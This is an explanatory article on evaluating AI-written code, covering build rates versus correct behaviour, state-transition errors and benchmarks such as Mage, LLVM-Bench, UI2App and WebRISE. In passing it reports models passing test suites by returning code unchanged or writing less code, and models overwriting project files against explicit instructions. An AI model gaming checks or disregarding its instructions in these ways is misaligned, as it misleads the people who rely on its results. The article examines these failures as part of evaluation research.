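The lack of security findings is only limited evidence that the code is secure. The detector groups related *routes*, the addresses at which a server accepts requests, and considers groups of at least four. It reports an unprotected route only if at least 90% of the group has the same protection, so it can't report anything in a group of fewer than ten. In a group of nine, for example, one route without a log-in check leaves 8 of 9 protected, or 89%. Another likely reason for the lack of findings, according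 to Mothukuri and Parizi, is that many of these projects apply log-in checks to the whole application at once.

### How many of the findings are real?

The framework reported at least one problem in 35 of the 43 repositories (81%). The paper gives no precision for these findings, and many may be wrong because the package detector assumes that a Python package has the same name in the registry as in the code. The same mistake affected Churilov's early figures. The detector may therefore report "import yaml" as a problem even if the manifest correctly lists PyYAML.

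One such mistake can produce several findings, because the framework passes the names of suspect packages to the detectors for symbols and internal calls. By the published rules, a correct program that imports yaml and calls one of its functions could produce three findings, one in each category. These three categories account for 713 of the 1,152 findings, but readers cannot tell from the paper how many of those are false. The problem affects only Python packages whose install and import names differ, and Mothukuri and Parizi say that most packages have matching names.

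A simple table of known exceptions would remove many of these errors, but users would still have to work out which package an unfamiliar import refers to. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports* (2025) reviewed 24 cases in which the import and package names differ, and found that models often left out the installation instructions that would have identified the package.

The repository results also lack a comparison with projects written by people. Undeclared settings and unreachable code are common in ordinary software, so some of the 1,152 findings would probably have appeared without AI.

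Even a perfect set of detectors would test only whether a project is internally consistent. If the server and the page both calculate the price for one night too many, the detectors would miss the error because the two calculations match. The version of the booking page that loses a booking when the visitor changes page could also pass all eight checks. Its files load in a valid order, but that doesn't determine the order in which a visitor clicks, and the code doesn't specify that the booking should survive a change of page.

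## Does a successful build predict correct behaviour?

A program that builds or passes every static check can still behave incorrectly, for example by losing a booking. The four views differ first on how often this happens. If nearly every program that builds also behaves correctly, measuring the build success rate can replace testing behaviour and takes less work. But if build success and correct behaviour are only weakly related, ranking models by build rate could put them in the wrong order.

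Part of the answer follows from the definitions. A failed build predicts failure with certainty. For a program that does build, the earlier equation for the stages gives

P(works, given built) = P(works) ÷ P(builds)

A program must build to work, so the chance that a built program works is the share of all programs that work divided by the share that build. If 25% of a model's programs build and 10% work, a program that has built has a 40% chance of working. If 98% build and 10% work, a successful build raises the chance only from 10% to 10.2%. An evaluator therefore learns much more from a successful build when few programs build.

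The equation also means that, within any one set of programs, those that build can't be less likely to work than those that don't. Yet *Mage* (Liu and Tatar, 2026) concludes that for small computer games the compile rate is "anti-correlated with functional correctness".

### The Mage experiment

The experiment uses 26 two-dimensional games for Unity, a game engine that developers program in C#. Each game has a different type of goal, such as collecting objects or avoiding guards. In one game, Ownership, the player steers a large blue box into eight small white boxes, which turn blue on contact. The player wins when all eight are blue.

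Four open-weight models, the largest with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), had to write a single C# file that constructs the whole game when Unity starts it. They worked from one of three descriptions:

- The *plain description* explains the type of goal in several pages of ordinary text.
- The *behaviour description* contains data that a script extracted from the finished game. It includes the names of the game's classes, the complete code of their methods, and the chain of events that leads to a win.
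- The *full-scene description* adds every object in the game, including the camera and the walls, with its position and appearance.

Each model tried each of the 26 games three times with each type of description. The largest full-scene descriptions were too long for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so Liu and Tatar left out that combination. The remaining 11 combinations of model and description type give 11 × 26 × 3 = 858 attempts.

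They scored the attempts in four ways:

1. *Compile success* means that Unity compiles the file without an error.
2. *Runtime success* means that the code that constructs the game also finishes, and Unity then exits cleanly. Nobody plays the game.
3. *Structural fidelity* compares the generated game with the original. It covers the names of scripts and objects, the types of components, and the tags, which are labels that code uses to find objects. Only attempts that ran receive this score.
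4. *Mechanism adherence* compares the events, conditions and effects that lead to a win or a loss. The evaluation reads them from the source code, so even a file that doesn't compile receives a score.

The last two are F1 scores. The mechanism figures below are for the steps that lead to a win.

| Description | Compiles | Runs | Mechanism F1, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54% | 43% | 0.12 for all four |
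| Behaviour | 19% | 14% | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Full scene | 29% | 21% | 0.61 to 0.96 |

For the three models other than Qwen2.5-Coder, 18% of attempts ran with the behaviour description and 21% with the full scene. The table shows a larger gap between the two structured descriptions because its full-scene row leaves out Qwen2.5-Coder, which rarely produced anything that ran.

Liu and Tatar conclude that models given a plain description write programs that run but contain almost none of the game. When given a structured description, the same models reproduce the game's logic, but their code often fails to compile.

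### Where the 0.12 comes from

Three games, Evade, Guard and Survive, have no winning steps in the reference data. The scoring rule gives a perfect 1 when both lists of steps are empty, so these games add 3/26, or about 0.12, to the average score whatever the model writes. The paper notes this in its results caption. All four models must have scored zero on the other 23 games.

The score does not count every working version of a game as correct, so a zero does not prove that a game is broken. The table compares the winning steps of Ownership with those of an invented version that plays identically.

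| Step | Original game | Same game with other names |
|---|---|---|
| The player touches a white box | ChangeColor handles the contact | WhiteBox handles the contact |
| All the boxes are blue | GoalManager notices that the count is complete | ScoreKeeper notices that the count is complete |

The score matches pairs of class names and events, so the version on the right gets zero for its steps. A model given only the plain description would have to guess the name GoalManager, which the original programmers chose. The structured descriptions supply that name, the code of the methods and the winning path, so a score near 1.00 mainly shows that the model copied from its input.

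The plain-description programs may still have been poor. Liu and Tatar describe many of them as tiny, with a single object or no construction code, but don't count them. None of the programs that ran contained any of the expected tags. In Ownership the tags are just "Player" and "MainCamera", which a model could easily have guessed.

Component types allow a fairer comparison, because Unity defines their names. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the best model at producing code that ran, the F1 for component types was 0.32 with the plain description, 0.48 with the behaviour description and 0.56 with the full scene. The structured descriptions seem to help, but the improvement is much smaller than the jump from 0.12 to 1.00.

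### Comparing prompts instead of programs

The negative relationship in *Mage* comes from comparing prompts. Liu and Tatar don't report whether programs that compiled were better or worse than those that failed under the same description. The results for individual models show little sign of a negative relationship. With the behaviour description, Qwen3-Coder's programs compiled most often (42%) and had the best mechanism score (1.00). DeepSeek's compile rate rose from 23% with the plain description to 42% with the full scene, and its mechanism score rose too.

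The mechanism score and the compile rate can move in opposite directions only because the mechanism score doesn't require a working game. Gemma-4 scored 0.92 with the full-scene description, although none of its 78 attempts compiled. Liu and Tatar acknowledge that they didn't test whether a person could win any of the games, so the experiment didn't directly measure functional correctness.

The results do support a narrower complaint from supporters of a single score, that a model can raise its build rate by writing less code. If each line independently has a 0.5% chance of containing a compile error, a 50-line program compiles 78% of the time and a 300-line program 22% of the time. The structured descriptions require much more code, and therefore more names that have to match. The compiler reported an unknown type 469 times in the programs from structured descriptions and never in the others.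 Compile rates are therefore hard to compare unless the programs are meant to do roughly the same thing.

### One model at 80% and at zero

*Knowledge-Conditioned, Single-Pass LLM Synthesis of Executable Unity Game Scenes* (Liu and Tatar, July 2026) is a much larger study by the same researchers, covering the same 26 types of game. Four open-weight models made 10,400 attempts without compiler feedback, and none produced a runnable game.

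In a quarter of the attempts, the model wrote code directly from the plain description. In the others it first wrote its own structured plan, in a format that ranged from free to strict, and then wrote code from the plan. One of the models worked in two styles of Unity programming, which makes five groups of 2,080 attempts. Averaging the published results over these groups gives the following:

| Outcome | Plain description | Strictest plan | All attempts |
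|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected before compiling, for example because the output contained no code | 8% | 59% | 48% |
| Compile error | 40% | 37% | 32% |
| Compiled, but had no valid starting point | 52% | 4% | 20% |
| Runnable | 0% | 0% | 0% |

About a fifth of the programs compiled, but none produced a working game. Many of those that compiled contained a plausible part of a game, such as a component for detecting contact, but no code to construct the scene. Liu and Tatar attribute this to the wording of the prompt. There were no working games at a compile rate of either 52% or 4%, so here the compile rate did not predict behaviour.

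Qwen3-Coder-30B took part in both studies. From plain descriptions, it produced code that ran in 80% of its attempts in *Mage*. In the later study it had to construct the game at start-up in the same way, and none of its 520 attempts from plain descriptions ran. The *Mage* prompt specified the name of the starting class and gave six rules for avoiding common Unity errors, and the model could write longer answers. The two studies differ in other ways too, but the model was the same, so the set-up must account for most of the gap. (The later paper describes *Mage* as also finding near-zero compilation, which is true of only a few of its combinations.)

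The study's main purpose was to classify 90,673 compiler errors. Liu and Tatar call an error *grounding* if fixing it requires knowledge of Unity, and *hygiene* if it is an ordinary C# mistake such as a missing semicolon. They conclude that the models mainly lack knowledge of Unity.

Their own example fits that conclusion badly. For a game about sneaking past guards, Qwen3-Coder attached six components that it had invented in its own plan, with names like GuardAI, but never wrote the code for them, which caused 31 errors. These components are missing internal dependencies, like the file that Claude's version of Celery tried to import, and the model could have written them without learning anything new about Unity.

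The number of errors is also a poor guide to how close a program is to working. Codestral, one of the four models, caused 76% of the errors because it often switched from writing C# to writing documentation partway through a file. One of its programs produced 2,066 error messages.

### Repairing a compiler

Successful builds are also rare in very large existing projects. *LLVM-Bench* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs to LLVM, a compiler toolkit of about 53 million lines of code. Its 423 tasks come from real bug reports and requests for improvements.

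For each task, a model returns a *patch*, a list of lines to remove and add. The evaluation applies the patch to the source code, builds LLVM and runs its test suite. The suite includes new tests that fail on the original code and pass with the human-written fix, so a patch that changes nothing can't succeed.

Four models tried every task in nine setups, six that gave the model a selection of files and three that let it explore the project as an agent. The agents' patches applied 37% of the time, built 22% of the time and resolved the issue 6.2% of the time. About 28% of the patches that built were correct, which is about four and a half times the rate for all the agents' patches.

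By the paper's breakdown, 64% of the incorrect patches did not apply, 18% applied but did not build, and 18% built but failed the tests. About half of the incorrect patches that applied therefore also compiled. The paper's text gives this share as 17.88%, which seems to be a slip, because the categories after compilation add up to 17.88% of all the incorrect patches, and 35.77% of all the incorrect patches applied.

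The results for SWE-agent, one of the three agents, show both how useful a build rate can be and how badly it can mislead:

| Model | Applied | Built | Resolved | Resolved, given built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3% | 40.2% | 7.8% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.0% | 23.4% | 4.3% | 18% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 27.9% | 20.3% | 3.8% | 19% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.3% | 18.0% | 10.9% | 60% |

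Among DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, the number of issues resolved rose almost in proportion to the build rate. DeepSeek resolved twice as many issues as Qwen because its patches built twice as often. Grok had the lowest build rate but resolved the most issues, 46 against DeepSeek's 33. Chance could explain that lead, but Grok's patches built less than half as often as DeepSeek's, so it would normally have resolved far fewer issues.

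Tian and colleagues don't explain why Grok's patches were so often correct once they built. The other models may have made more harmless but useless changes. For example, a patch that only adds a comment will build without resolving anything.

Changing the agent can also move the build rate and the number of resolved issues in opposite directions. When Gemini was run with a different agent, Live-SWE-agent, its build rate fell from 23.4% to 6.9%, but the number of issues it resolved rose from 18 to 20.

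Building is a good way to filter individual patches when few of them build. Tian and colleagues collected the 12 agent patches for each issue, discarded those that did not apply or build, removed duplicates and had a model choose from the rest. This resolved 21% to 22% of the issues, compared with 7.3% for a random choice from all 12. Some of the improvement probably came from the model's choice rather than the filtering.

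Stronger models have come out since, and they may fail at different stages. But the low build rates are due to the task as well as the models. According to Tian and colleagues, SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Flash solves 78% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where the projects are much smaller.

### Complete Python projects

About 82% of the incorrect LLVM patches failed before any test could run. Pan and colleagues found almost the reverse for complete Python projects, where only 17.2% of failures came before the tests. They examined 446 generated projects and more than 4,500 test records, and this share was usually between 15% and 20%, whichever model wrote the code.

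The later failures varied. DeepSeek-V3's version of a text-formatting library, for example, ran but turned bold tags into visible symbols, although the tests required it to keep the tags. No model passed more than 45% of the functional tests on average, even though the prompt specified the module and package names.

Pan and colleagues also tried to remove the early failures by adding a step that repaired missing dependencies and build files in GPT-5.2's projects. The repairs did not improve the functional score, which went from 41.8% to 40.2%. This result covers only one model, but it fits the breakdown of the failures.

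Some of the contrast with LLVM comes from the type of task. The most common failure in LLVM was a patch that didn't apply, which can't happen in a new project.

How well a successful build predicts correct behaviour also depends on the programming language. GPT-4o's version of Folium, a Python library for making maps, lacked a method called add_to. In Python, calling a missing method causes a failure at runtime, whereas the C# compiler usually reports the error during the build. Liu and Tatar counted 1,590 errors of this type in their Unity programs, which are written in C#.

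### Small changes to C projects

C compilers also catch many wrong names, but a successful build can still be a poor guide to correct behaviour when the change is small. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to redo 212 past changes from eight open-source C projects. Of these, 187 were bug fixes, with a median of four changed lines, and 25 were small new features. Each change involved a single function, and the model received the whole file and a description of the change.

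The researchers then compiled the code and ran the project's test suite if one was available. Two PhD students also compared every patch with the human version and traced how the patch handled relevant inputs.

| Model | Compiled | Passed the test suite | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 143 of 157 (91%) | 124 of 157 (79%) | 69 of 212 (33%) |
| Ministral3 14B | 117 of 157 (75%) | 84 of 157 (54%) | 34 of 212 (16%) |
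| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 98 of 157 (62%) | 77 of 157 (49%) | 48 of 198 (24%) |

GPT-4o comes first on every measure. Ministral3's code compiled more often than Qwen3-Coder's but was correct less often. This comparison is slightly unfair to Qwen3-Coder, because the computer did not have enough memory to run it on 14 of the largest files. The last column excludes those files, but the first two apparently count some of them as failures.

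Passing the test suite was little better evidence that a patch was correct than compiling was. In FFmpeg, a program for processing audio and video, all 56 of GPT-4o's tested patches passed, but the students judged only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches to be correct, so at least 46 of the passing patches were wrong. Across the seven projects with test suites, at least 64 of GPT-4o's 124 passing patches were wrong.

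Many of the original changes came without a test for the fault they fixed. The old code already passed the existing tests, so a model could pass by returning it unchanged. GPT-4o returned the code unchanged 15 times and Qwen3-Coder 47 times. In one case, Qwen3-Coder was asked to stop jansson, a library for reading data, from using memory after releasing it, but it changed nothing and the fault remained.

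Writing no code can improve results on other measures as well. A static checking tool gave 53 warnings for Qwen3-Coder's patches and 61 for the human versions, but Chong and colleagues point out that 44 of the model's patches were empty or incomplete.

GPT-4o's compile rate may be somewhat lower than 91%. The manual review lists 18 of its FFmpeg patches as failing to compile, while the test results list none. Both can be true only if all 18 are among the 19 FFmpeg patches without test results. If the manual review is right, about 86% of GPT-4o's patches compiled, still far more than the 33% that were correct.

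### Agents that run but do the wrong job

In some recent evaluations, models write systems that have no obvious build step. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a model must write an AI agent for a business task, such as checking invoices or rebooking flights. The model first interviews a simulated customer and explores the company's data, and the evaluation then runs the finished agent on new cases. The nearest equivalent to a successful build is delivering an agent that starts and exchanges data in the required format.

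Srivastava and colleagues sorted 190 failed or low-scoring attempts into three types. In 28, the model delivered nothing. In the rest, it delivered an agent that either failed the interface and execution checks or ran but scored poorly.

All 28 empty-handed attempts came from GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Whether a model delivers anything at all therefore no longer separates the other four, although their overall scores in the benchmark's own framework were far apart:

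| Model | Attempts that delivered nothing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 39.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17 | 0% |

All seven models failed the stricter interface and execution checks at least once, so a success rate for those checks could still be informative, even for the best models.

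The overall score partly measures reliability of this kind. Each model builds every agent three times, and the score for each test case is the lowest of the three results. If two of the three agents score 80% and the third doesn't work, the model gets zero for the task, although the average is 53%. A model with a score of zero may therefore have written some good agents.

Many agents that ran still did the wrong job, and missing information was one likely cause. The simulated customer reveals some requirements only when asked. Claude Opus 5 obtained 65% of them, the most of any model, while human participants obtained 83%. Attempts that uncovered more requirements tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.34), but mostly because the stronger models did better at both. A build can succeed even if the model never asked whether refunds need a manager's approval.

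### When a build rate still separates models

The ratio between two models' end-to-end scores is the ratio of their build rates multiplied by the ratio of their conditional scores, which shows how much of the gap comes from building. The table includes two benchmarks from earlier sections. For Vibe Code Bench, it uses the share of applications that started as the build rate.

| Comparison | End-to-end ratio | Due to building | Due to behaviour once built |
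|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM-Bench, SWE-agent: DeepSeek to Qwen | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| LLVM-Bench, SWE-agent: Grok to DeepSeek | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Vibe Code Bench: five best models to five weakest | 6.0 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| OpenHarmony Bench, after repair: GLM-5.2 to Kimi-K3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If every model in a comparison builds at least 95% of its programs, differences in build rate can change the ratio between two models' scores by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. The build rate is then *saturated*, and it can affect which model ranks higher only when their scores are nearly tied. The build rates of GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.5 were almost saturated on the web pages of I-WebGenBench, but the two models differed widely in interaction. If build rates range from 20% to 40%, building alone can double a model's score.

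Whether the build rate saturates depends on both the model and the task. On the same web pages, MiMo-V2.5 built only about two thirds of its programs in one field, so the build rate still separates it from GPT-5.4. A model that nearly always builds small web pages may still fail often in an unfamiliar game engine or a project the size of LLVM. The build rate is therefore likely to become useful again on harder tasks.

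A build rate ranks models reliably only if their programs attempt about the same amount and are about equally good once they build. Grok's patches for LLVM did not meet the second condition. Its build rate of 18% would have put it last, but 60% of the patches that built were correct, so its developers could probably gain most by getting more patches to build. If all of Grok's patches that applied had also built, and had been correct at the same 60% rate, it would have resolved about 26% of the issues instead of 11%.

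## Where programs that build go wrong: errors of state

A program that builds can still lose the result of a user's action. For example, the booking page loses a booking when the user changes pages. This is a *state-transition error*, in which an action leaves the program in a state other than the one its specification requires. Such errors are easy to miss because every button may work when a tester tries it by itself.

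### The booking page as a state machine

A *state machine* lists the states that something can be in and the events that move it from one to another. On a hotel booking site, for example, a room on a given night is free until a guest presses Book. The site then holds it while the guest enters their card details. If the guest cancels before paying, the room becomes free again. If they cancel after paying, the booking stays in a cancelled state until the refund completes, and nobody else can book the room before then.

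| Current state | Book | Pay | Cancel | Refund completes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Held | – | – | – |
| Held | – | Paid | Free | – |
| Paid | – | – | Cancelled | – |
| Cancelled | – | – | – | Free |

Each cell shows the next state. The five filled cells are the valid transitions, and a dash means that nothing should happen. A program can depart from this table in several ways:

- A transition is *missing* if Cancel does nothing while the room is held. The room stays unavailable although nobody wants it.
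- A transition is *wrong* if cancelling a paid booking frees the room at once. If the site sends refunds only for bookings in the cancelled state, the guest never gets the money back.
- A *forbidden* transition occurs if Pay works on a cancelled booking. A guest who still has the payment page open in another tab could pay for a room they have given up.

Models make similar mistakes when they write state machines directly. *RealEmbedBench* (2026), a benchmark of software for embedded devices, analyses 50 incorrect state machines. In 22% of them, the model had oversimplified the rules for changing state, and in 14% it had made the states too complicated. Some programs checked the right condition in the wrong state, as if the booking page marked a room as paid before checking whether the card had worked.

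Omissions may be more common than inventions. In *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o extracted state machines from written descriptions. Both had higher precision than recall on average, so they left out correct elements more often than they added wrong ones. Both models are now old, however.

### Why pressing each button once is not enough

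Suppose a tester presses Book, Pay and Cancel, in that order. This tries every button and reaches all four states, but the tester never cancels a room that is only held, so the missing transition goes unnoticed. Two measures describe how thorough such a test is:

State coverage = states reached ÷ all states

Transition coverage = valid transitions tried ÷ all valid transitions

The test covers all four states but only three of the five transitions. To cover all five, the tester could press Book, Cancel, Book, Pay and Cancel, and then wait for the refund.

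Even that test can miss a fault. Suppose the site fails to delete the old booking after a refund, so the room looks free but the next guest can't book it. The tester pressed Book twice, but never after a refund. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Advanced Level Syllabus* (2025), a standard text for professional software testers, describes a stricter measure called *1-switch coverage*, which requires testing every valid pair of consecutive transitions. The test covers five of the booking page's six pairs. Pressing Book once more at the end would cover the sixth and reveal the fault.

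Testers can also cover sequences of three or more transitions, but the number of sequences can grow exponentially with their length. ISTQB recommends covering all of these longer sequences only where unexpected orders of events pose a high risk.

None of these measures covers invalid transitions. TMAP's *State Transition Testing*, a guide to the technique, says testers should try invalid transitions as well as valid ones. The booking page has eleven invalid transitions, one for each dash in the table. Some are hard to test through the page because a well-designed page hides the buttons that would trigger them, such as the Pay button once the guest has cancelled.

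### Scoring a page by its transitions

*WebRISE* uses similar formulas to score the generated page instead of the test. Its 442 tasks contain 5,495 required transitions. For each one, a browser agent repeats the steps that lead to the starting state, then performs the action and checks the result. The transition score is the share of transitions that pass. The state score is the share of states the agent can reach through passing transitions.

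If Pay were broken on the booking page, the agent could still book a room and cancel the hold, but it could not reach the paid or cancelled states. The page would score 2/4 for states and 2/5 for transitions. A single fault would therefore make three transitions fail, much as a broken sign-up form makes an application fail all its workflows in Vibe Code Bench.

GPT-5.5 did best of the 14 models, passing 65.6% of the transitions. Visual quality was a poor predictor of the pass rate. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, working from Markdown specifications, scored 80.8 for visual quality but passed only 15.5% of the transitions.

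The researchers also planted 25 state-related faults in working pages. The *WebRISE* method detected 16 of them. An evaluation that checked each action's expected result separately detected eight under a lenient rule and one under a strict rule. Modelling the states evidently helps, although *WebRISE* still missed nine faults.

### How errors add up over many steps

Longer sequences also give a program more chances to fail. If each step works 98% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that 20 steps all work is

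0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

About a third of the sequences fail even though only one step in 50 does. If each step worked 99% of the time, 82% of the sequences would succeed.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reverses this calculation to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level. If p is the accuracy per step and s is the chosen success rate, the number of steps is ln(s) ÷ ln(p). For a 50% success rate, that gives 34 steps at 98% accuracy and 69 at 99%. This one-point improvement looks trivial on a single-step test, but it doubles the feasible task length.

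The formula assumes that accuracy is constant, that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Generated programs often break the independence assumption, because several steps may depend on the same code. If Book works once, it will probably work again. Suppose that 98 programs out of 100 are perfect, and the other two have a broken sign-up form that makes all 20 steps fail. The average step works 98% of the time, and 98% of the sequences succeed, whereas the formula predicts 67%.

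The assumptions can also be wrong when a model carries out a long task itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models' accuracy changes over a long task and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) attributes many failures on long tasks to small errors that accumulate as a model carries out simple steps, even when the overall plan is obvious.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tested the execution of MD5, a procedure that calculates a short fingerprint of a file, over a transcript of 196 steps. At 98% accuracy per step, the chance of completing all 196 without an error would be about 2%. The paper presents its result as evidence against such pessimistic estimates, but its method included extra checks to make the arithmetic reliable. An ordinary run without them may do much worse.

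### Rebuilding applications from screenshots

*UI2App* separately measures how well generated applications handle different kinds of state. It uses 95 projects from GitHub, selected from 4,254 candidates by automatic filtering and expert review. For each project, the model receives between 3 and 14 screenshots and has to write a working application in React and TypeScript. The prompt asks for the interactions that the screenshots imply but doesn't describe them.

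The evaluation sorts interactions into seven categories and three *scopes*, which describe how far the effect of an action has to reach:

| Scope | What has to change | Categories that usually belong here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One part of the page | Toggles, expanding panels, form checks, notifications |
| 2 | Data that several parts share | Searching and sorting lists, creating and editing data |
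| 3 | Data that survives a change of page | State shared between pages |

Two experts decide from the screenshots which categories each application needs and at what scope. A model then reads the generated code and looks at screenshots of the result to judge each category as working (1), partly working (0.5) or failed (0), and its scores closely matched those of human testers on a sample. The score for one application is

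Score = Σ (smaller of the built and required scopes × result) ÷ Σ required scopes

Categories that the model left out count as zero. For example, suppose that the screenshots of the booking site imply four categories:

| Category | Required scope | What the model built | Built scope | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding panel | 1 | The date picker opens | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Form check | 1 | Nothing checks the number of nights | – | 0 | 0 of 1 |
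| List of bookings | 2 | Sorting works, searching doesn't | 2 | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |
| Shared between pages | 3 | The booking vanishes on the next page | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 of 3 |

The application gets 2.5 of 7 points, or 35.7 out of 100. The vanishing booking lowers the score twice, because it reduces both the built scope and the result. If the judge called that feature a complete failure, the total would fall to 2 points, or 28.6.

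The choice of weights makes little difference to the ranking. The six models stayed in the same order when the researchers weighted all three scopes equally.

### Results by scope

Applications that still don't build after up to three rounds of repair score zero in the main results. The table also shows the conditional score for interaction.

| Model | Built | Visual fidelity | Interaction | Interaction, built only | Persistence across pages |
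|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 71.3 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 15.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 55.5 | 19.7 | 25.6 | at most 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 82.1% | 58.5 | 15.3 | 18.7 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.9% | 73.2 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.2% | 58.8 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.6% | 33.2 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the appearance of the applications best, but its interaction score was less than a quarter of Claude's. Failed builds explain almost none of that gap, since nearly all of Gemini's applications built successfully. They matter much more for GLM-4.6V, which moves from last place to fourth when only applications that built are scored, although those may have been the easier ones.

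Claude's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. When each model built a sample of 45 applications three times, Claude's interaction score stayed between 36 and 38, while Gemini's never exceeded 13. But all six models have successors, which may do better.

Every model had difficulty with persistence across pages. Only 57 of the applications needed it, so Claude's score of 15.8 is equivalent to nine fully working applications, a score of 3.5 to two, and a score of 1.8 to one. The order of the other five models therefore depends on a single application and means very little, but all five clearly did badly.

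An online shop from the benchmark illustrates such failures. In each version, the tester added a T-shirt to the cart and then opened the cart page. Claude's version listed the shirt and updated the total. In GPT-5.4's version, the counter at the top of the page changed to 1, but the cart page still showed an empty cart because its code never read the list of items. In Gemini's version, nothing changed. I-WebGenBench's probe would have counted GPT-5.4's add-to-cart button as working.

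### Why the builds failed

The six models left 101 applications that still failed after repair. The *UI2App* team sorted them into nine types, which fall into five groups:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Importing a name that doesn't exist or doesn't match | 41 |
| Overwriting project files that the evaluators had supplied | 26 |
| A syntax error or a crash on launch | 16 |
| Using a package without declaring it | 11 |
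| A wrong path to another file | 7 |

The count includes some launch failures, because an application passes only if its home page also appears. One of GLM-4.6V's applications built successfully and then crashed because a file used a component it never imported. Vite doesn't check types, so nothing caught the mistake earlier.

In 39 of the 101 cases, the model had broken an explicit instruction, such as the one not to replace the supplied files.

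### Failing to infer and failing to implement

Screenshots don't fully determine how an application should behave. A search box might respond to each letter, to the Enter key or to a button. The *UI2App* rules accept any of these, but the model still has to work out that the box should search something. The low scores on *UI2App* therefore include both cases where the model didn't realise a feature was needed and cases where it did but wrote faulty code.

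One application was a musical instrument that runs in the browser. The nine screenshots showed note pads and keyboard labels but no mention of sound. Kimi K2.5 wrote an instrument that plays notes. Four other models produced silent pads, and GLM-4.6V's version failed to build. The four models with silent pads may have failed to infer that the pads should make sound. GPT-5.4's shopping cart is more clearly a failure of implementation, since the model wrote code for adding items but didn't connect it to the cart page.

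Running the same tasks with a written list of the required interactions would help to separate failures to infer those interactions from failures to code them. *WebRISE* makes a related comparison by presenting each task in five formats. With a video of the page in use, models passed an average of 8.8 percentage points more transitions than with a text description, and met 10.6 points more of the unstated requirements, such as updating a count after the user deletes an item. Models did better when shown the behaviour, so part of the problem is inference. But even GPT-5.5, in its best format, failed about a third of the transitions, so much of the difficulty is probably in writing the code.

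### Errors that appear only in the final result

State errors also occur in programs without a page to click on. An *API* is a set of functions that one piece of software offers to others, and programs often have to call several of these functions in the right order. *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced StateEval, a benchmark of 120 tasks that require such sequences of calls. The tasks cover a service that stores user sessions in a database, calculations with PyTorch (a library for machine learning), and ElevenLabs' tools for generating speech.

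Instead of writing tasks by hand, the researchers began with working programs:

1. A generator builds a valid sequence of five API calls. It keeps track of the state after each call, so that it only picks calls that are possible at that point.
2. It may add a branch, so that the program does different things depending on the value of a variable.
3. Two copies of GPT-4.1 turn the program into instructions in ordinary language, one by writing them and the other by criticising them. People then remove unclear tasks.
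4. The original program runs, and the evaluation records the resulting state, such as the contents of the database. The tested model's program has to produce the same state.

GPT-4.1 had the best pass@1, at 56%. It passed 78% of the PyTorch tasks but less than half that share of the database tasks, so it isn't very accurate to treat the five calls as independent and equally difficult. If they were, 56% would correspond to a success rate of about 89% per call.

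Huang and colleagues divided the failures into syntax errors, crashes and wrong results. In the speech tasks, wrong results made up between 52% and 83% of failures, depending on the model. A program might place a phone call but use the wrong voice. Because the speech tools accept many kinds of input, the program runs without crashing, and the mistake appears only when the evaluation checks the final state.

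PyTorch is stricter. If a step produces a table of numbers with the wrong dimensions, a later calculation often fails and the program crashes. The same kind of mistake can therefore cause a crash in one setting and a wrong result in another. An evaluation that checked only whether the programs ran to the end would miss most of the failures in the speech tasks.

Checking the final state can miss mistakes that cancel out. If a program mistakenly books two rooms and then cancels one, the database may end up correct even though the guest has received two confirmation emails.

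### Faults that arrive with later changes

A working application can also develop state errors when its user asks for changes. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, a commercial service that builds applications from requests in ordinary language. Each system built a scheduler for speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. The researchers then gave all three systems the same requests for an added feature, a reorganisation and a change to an existing feature. After each stage, they compared the result with expectations they had written in advance.

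They found 23 distinct failures, which they grouped into five categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Output that doesn't match its source | Clicking on one image opens another |
| A rule lost in a later change | A task can go straight from "not started" to "finished" |
| A control without its effect | Dropping a card on the archive doesn't archive it |
| A working feature broken by a change | Cards no longer show their status |
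| Incomplete persistence | After a reload, different images are marked as favourites |

The task board is a clear example of a program allowing a forbidden transition. An early request had ruled out moving a task directly from "not started" to "finished", but all three systems dropped this rule when the researchers asked them to turn the board into a whiteboard. A test of the new whiteboard alone would probably pass, so an evaluator has to repeat the old tests after each change.

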